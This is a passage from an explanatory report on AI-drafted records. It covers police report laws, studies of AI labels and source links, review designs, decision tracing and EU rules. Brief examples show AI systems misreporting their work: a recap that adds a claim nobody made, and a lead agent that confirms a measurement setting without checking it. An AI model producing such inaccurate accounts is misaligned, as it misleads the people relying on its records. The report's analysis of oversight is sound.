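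The University of Sydney's *Truth can be obscured by bodycam footage* (2020) describes a study in which watching bodycam footage usually made people's statements more complete and accurate, but led some to leave out true details. An audio-based draft could cause such omissions more often. If an officer saw a man clench his fists but didn't say so aloud, the draft won't mention it, and the detail exists only in the officer's memory.

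Adams suggests that officers write or dictate their own account first, let the AI put it into shape, and then edit every sentence. That would at least record what the officer remembered before seeing the software's version.

### What California and Utah require

Two US states have passed laws on AI-drafted reports. Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025, and California's governor later signed *SB 524*.

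| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to readers | Names every AI program used and states that AI wrote all or part of the report | States that the report contains AI-generated content |
| Officer's confirmation | A signature confirming that the officer reviewed the report and that its facts are true | A certification that the author read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| First AI draft | The agency must keep it as long as the official report | No requirement |
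| Record of use | The agency must record who used the AI and which footage it drew on | No requirement |

The main difference is whether a defence lawyer can see the first draft. In Utah, the lawyer can learn that AI helped to write a report but may have no way to tell which sentences it wrote. EFF complains that the software obscures this. In California, the lawyer could compare the first draft with the signed report and see what the officer changed. If the officer changed nothing, the lawyer would have good reason to ask how closely the officer read the draft.

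The comparison has limits. California requires agencies to keep the first draft but not later AI versions, so those may be lost. The law also requires a record of which footage the AI used, but does not itself require the agency to keep that footage. If a sentence is unchanged, the officer may have checked it carefully or never read it. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which presumably stops lawyers from treating the software's mistakes as the officer's claims.

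Utah's law applies to any police record that generative AI helped to create, while California's definition covers only software that drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. An ordinary chatbot into which an officer types notes may therefore fall outside California's definition.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill that would have gone further, would have required police agencies to publish which safeguards their software offers and whether officers can switch them off. Its examples of safeguards included a minimum amount of human editing and a setting that inserts obvious errors into a draft, which an attentive officer should find. The bill passed the state Senate 28 to 0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that it came back from the House in March without becoming law.

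## Which ways of keeping a record protect a group's judgement?

California's law on police reports combines three measures that any team could adopt: a notice that AI wrote the text, a stored first draft and a person's signature. A team can also link entries to their sources and write down doubts and rejected options. Good experiments support some of these measures, while others are mostly common sense.

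### What a label changes

A label such as "written by AI" is meant for readers who would trust a text less if they knew where it came from. It is easy to add but often has little effect. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

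The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, but the label made no detectable difference to their opinions or to how accurate they thought the message was. Calling the AI an expert may have offset some distrust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey of a representative sample of UK adults, found that an AI label made text seem less accurate but had little other effect.

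Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When people saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for, their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. The label alone didn't reduce the effect, probably because at least 98 percent of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had talked to an AI.

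A recap doesn't normally argue for a side, so revealing its instructions might achieve less. But Tomasz would still learn much more from "Ruth asked for the case for the bank" than from "AI-generated".

Labels can also have side effects. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible. A team that labels half its AI text may therefore make the unlabelled half more persuasive. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study of news articles in which detailed notices about AI use led more readers to check sources but also reduced their trust.

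Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI label still affects readers months later. The nearest evidence is about warnings on false news. These can wear off through the sleeper effect, in which people remember a claim but forget why they distrusted it. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, told people that three invented headlines were false. Warnings shown before or with a headline reduced belief at first. Two weeks later, people judged an average of 1.36 of the three headlines to be true, and the type of warning made no detectable difference. *Source memory for advertisements* found that labelling a claim as advertising reduced its credibility at first, but the reduction was much smaller in a later test.

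A label in a record has one advantage over these warnings, because anyone who reopens the file sees it again. It doesn't help when people rely on memory, or when someone copies the labelled sentence into a briefing without the label.

Software should also add the label at the time of writing. In *The AI Memory Gap*, people correctly recalled an idea's source a week later about 92 percent of the time when they had worked alone, but only 38 percent of the time when the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. If Ruth labels the March minutes from memory in April, she may well mislabel them.

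### Links that people follow

A link from an entry to its source lets readers check whether the entry matches what somebody said, but most people don't click. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed web browsing by 900 US adults during March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits. The researchers counted only clicks on the first three sources, and many searches are too trivial to need checking.

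Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Despite this instruction, the students seldom clicked on references. The click rate was only about 12 percent for ChatGPT, whose references they used most. They mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

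People who need a record for their work may behave differently. In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, doctors who relied on summaries with source links often reviewed patients' records faster, with no loss of accuracy. Clinicians in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* found it easy to check a summary one sentence at a time. A measure of how many errors such links help doctors catch would be more useful.

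Whether people check a record probably depends on how much work it takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations of an AI's advice reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice was easier than doing the task unaided. A link in the library's recap should therefore open the transcript at Ines's remark, not at the start of an hour-long meeting. One careful reader may be enough, if that person corrects the record for everyone. The transcript can confirm only what Ines said, so the team still needs a second source to check whether she was right.

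### Tracing a decision

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (November 2026), Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues traced whole decisions back to the ideas and evidence behind them. The paper describes three sessions at an X-ray facility in New York State, where one scientist worked with a team of AI agents to map samples made of tiny crystals. A lead agent passed work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and reported the results.

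The system kept all 4,794 messages between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. After each experiment, an AI model reconstructed the decisions from these messages. Two AI raters classified each message by purpose without seeing who had sent it. Two further passes picked out individual ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. The model then looked for the ideas and evidence behind each decision, and kept a link only if at least two of three AI verifiers agreed. It also searched forward from each idea to see whether the team had adopted, postponed or declined it.

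Depending on the session, 44 to 52 percent of decisions drew on another participant's idea or evidence. A log listing only the person who decided would therefore omit a contributor about half the time.

Luthra and colleagues checked the tracing by giving samples to people and to two models from a different company. A chain from source to decision passed only if every link and every name in it was right. The two models confirmed 79 to 94 percent of the chains, and a human annotator, who checked far fewer, confirmed 62 to 86 percent. When the researchers kept only the chains that both models accepted, the share of decisions that drew on someone else fell to between 37 and 46 percent, so the estimate of "about half" may be slightly high.

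The log also shows how errors came to light. Between 59 and 68 percent of corrections involved at least two participants. In one session, the scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed that setting but didn't check the actual spacing. The scientist then noticed on a map that the points were still 0.05 mm apart, and another agent fixed the program.

This evidence comes from one scientist and one system, and most of the participants were AI agents. The study had no comparison team without a log, so it doesn't show that tracing improves decisions. The method also needs a nearly complete written record, and the library team may settle much of the matter in conversation. Reasons are hard to recover later. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Kalinin and others, who tried to reconstruct decisions from the records of laboratory instruments but could not fully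 recover why people had made them.

### Making the reviewer think

Human review should catch errors before an entry becomes official, but reviewers often miss them, as the doctors did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. Some designs therefore make people think before they accept an AI system's suggestions.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The three designs made others click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. Results did not differ detectably between the three designs, so the last column combines them.

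| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Designs that make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| How complex the system felt, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The designs more than tripled the share of questions people answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The designs also made the system feel more complex. People who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a team shouldn't choose a review process by how pleasant it is.

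Later work applies the idea to text. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is about the plans an AI writing assistant proposes, and warns that interrupting people too much can tire them and make their work worse. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people judged claims better when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation.

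For a recap, the review screen could require Ruth to answer "How does Ines know this?" before she approves the line about the network. The system could also send each line to the person it quotes. Ines would have one sentence to check, and she is the person most likely to notice that the recap left out "probably". Neither idea seems to have been tested in a real team, and if a question appeared beside every line, people would soon answer it without thinking.

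### Reasons, doubts and rejected options

A tidy entry can leave out why a group did something. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a clinician's online post about an AI-written hospital summary. The summary listed a patient's medicines but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or say whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician could already see the medicines in another record and needed the reasoning.

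Software teams have a format for recording the reasons behind decisions. In 2011 the programmer Michael Nygard proposed writing a short file for each important design decision, with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. If the team later changes its mind, it keeps the old file and marks it as superseded.

Other teams could add three fields. One lists the rejected options and the case for each, so that nobody later assumes the team overlooked them. Another records doubts and who holds them. The third gives a date or event that reopens the decision, which helps when facts become outdated. These fields take time to fill in, and some people may keep their doubts to themselves if their names will be recorded.

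Experiments on whether such a format improves group decisions are hard to find, but Voigtlaender and colleagues found a benefit from listing the facts about each option, which gives some indirect support.

The evidence on disagreement itself is better. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) had 201 employees and managers make a decision in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed looked for information less one-sidedly, and real disagreement helped more than appointing a devil's advocate.

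An AI system can also play devil's advocate, as the facilitator sometimes did in the professor experiment by Córdova and colleagues. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested this in groups that were already getting advice from another AI system. Groups seemed to rely on the advice more sensibly when the devil's advocate argued against it, without much extra work for the members.

A team should probably record its members' real objections before asking an AI system for others. It should also label the AI's objections as such, or a later reader may think a colleague holds them.

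### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on marking AI text and on human oversight. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those on oversight (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*; Ropes & Gray, *You Talkin to Me*). The transparency rules in Article 50 started on time, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that they apply regardless of a system's level of risk.

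| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market |
| Users must disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public | 2 August 2026 |
| People must be able to oversee high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
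| The same, for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the extra time. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that there are official guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on marking.

These rules do little for a team that reads its own minutes. A mark that software can detect may be invisible to a colleague. The duty to disclose AI text covers publications on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

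The oversight rule, Article 14, is closer to what a team needs. It requires the people overseeing a system to be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. But software that takes notes at a library's meetings is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the team would have to adopt such a rule voluntarily.

### One entry, rewritten

Suppose Ruth, Tomasz and Paul chose the annexe in April, and the AI system logged their decision like this:

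> The annexe is the best site. It has a network connection, so it can take the new computers. The team considered the bank but found it less suitable.

The table shows a better version, with the reason for each change.

| Part | New wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | On 14 April, Ruth, Tomasz and Paul chose the annexe, provided it has a network connection. Ines was away. | Readers can see who decided, on what condition, and that the person who had seen the plans was absent. |
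| Network | Ines, 10 March: "The annexe has probably got a network. I've only seen the plans, though." Links: her remark in the transcript; the network page of the plans. | Her own words keep the doubt and the evidence, and each link opens at the right place. |
| New computers | (Deleted) | Nobody said this. The AI system added it. |
| Reasons | Lower rent. Longer lease (Ruth asked the owner). Large room (Tomasz has seen it). Step-free entrance (Paul has seen it). | One name beside a fact shows whom to ask. |
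| Rejected option | The bank is on the high street, free at once and has parking, but costs more. | If the annexe falls through, the team doesn't have to start again. |
| Doubts | Tomasz expects fewer families to come if the branch leaves the high street. | The team can check later whether he was right. |
| Next check | Paul will have an electrician test the connection by 24 April. If there is none, the team will reopen the decision. Nobody signs the lease before then. | The test doesn't depend on the recap or the plans, and the result arrives while the team can still change its mind. |
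| Who wrote this | AI draft from the transcript. Ruth has checked it, except for Ines's line, which Ines will check on 20 April. | "Checked by Ruth" alone would suggest that she could vouch for the network. |

Writing the new entry might take ten minutes, which is reasonable for a decision about a year's lease but far too long for an order of chairs.
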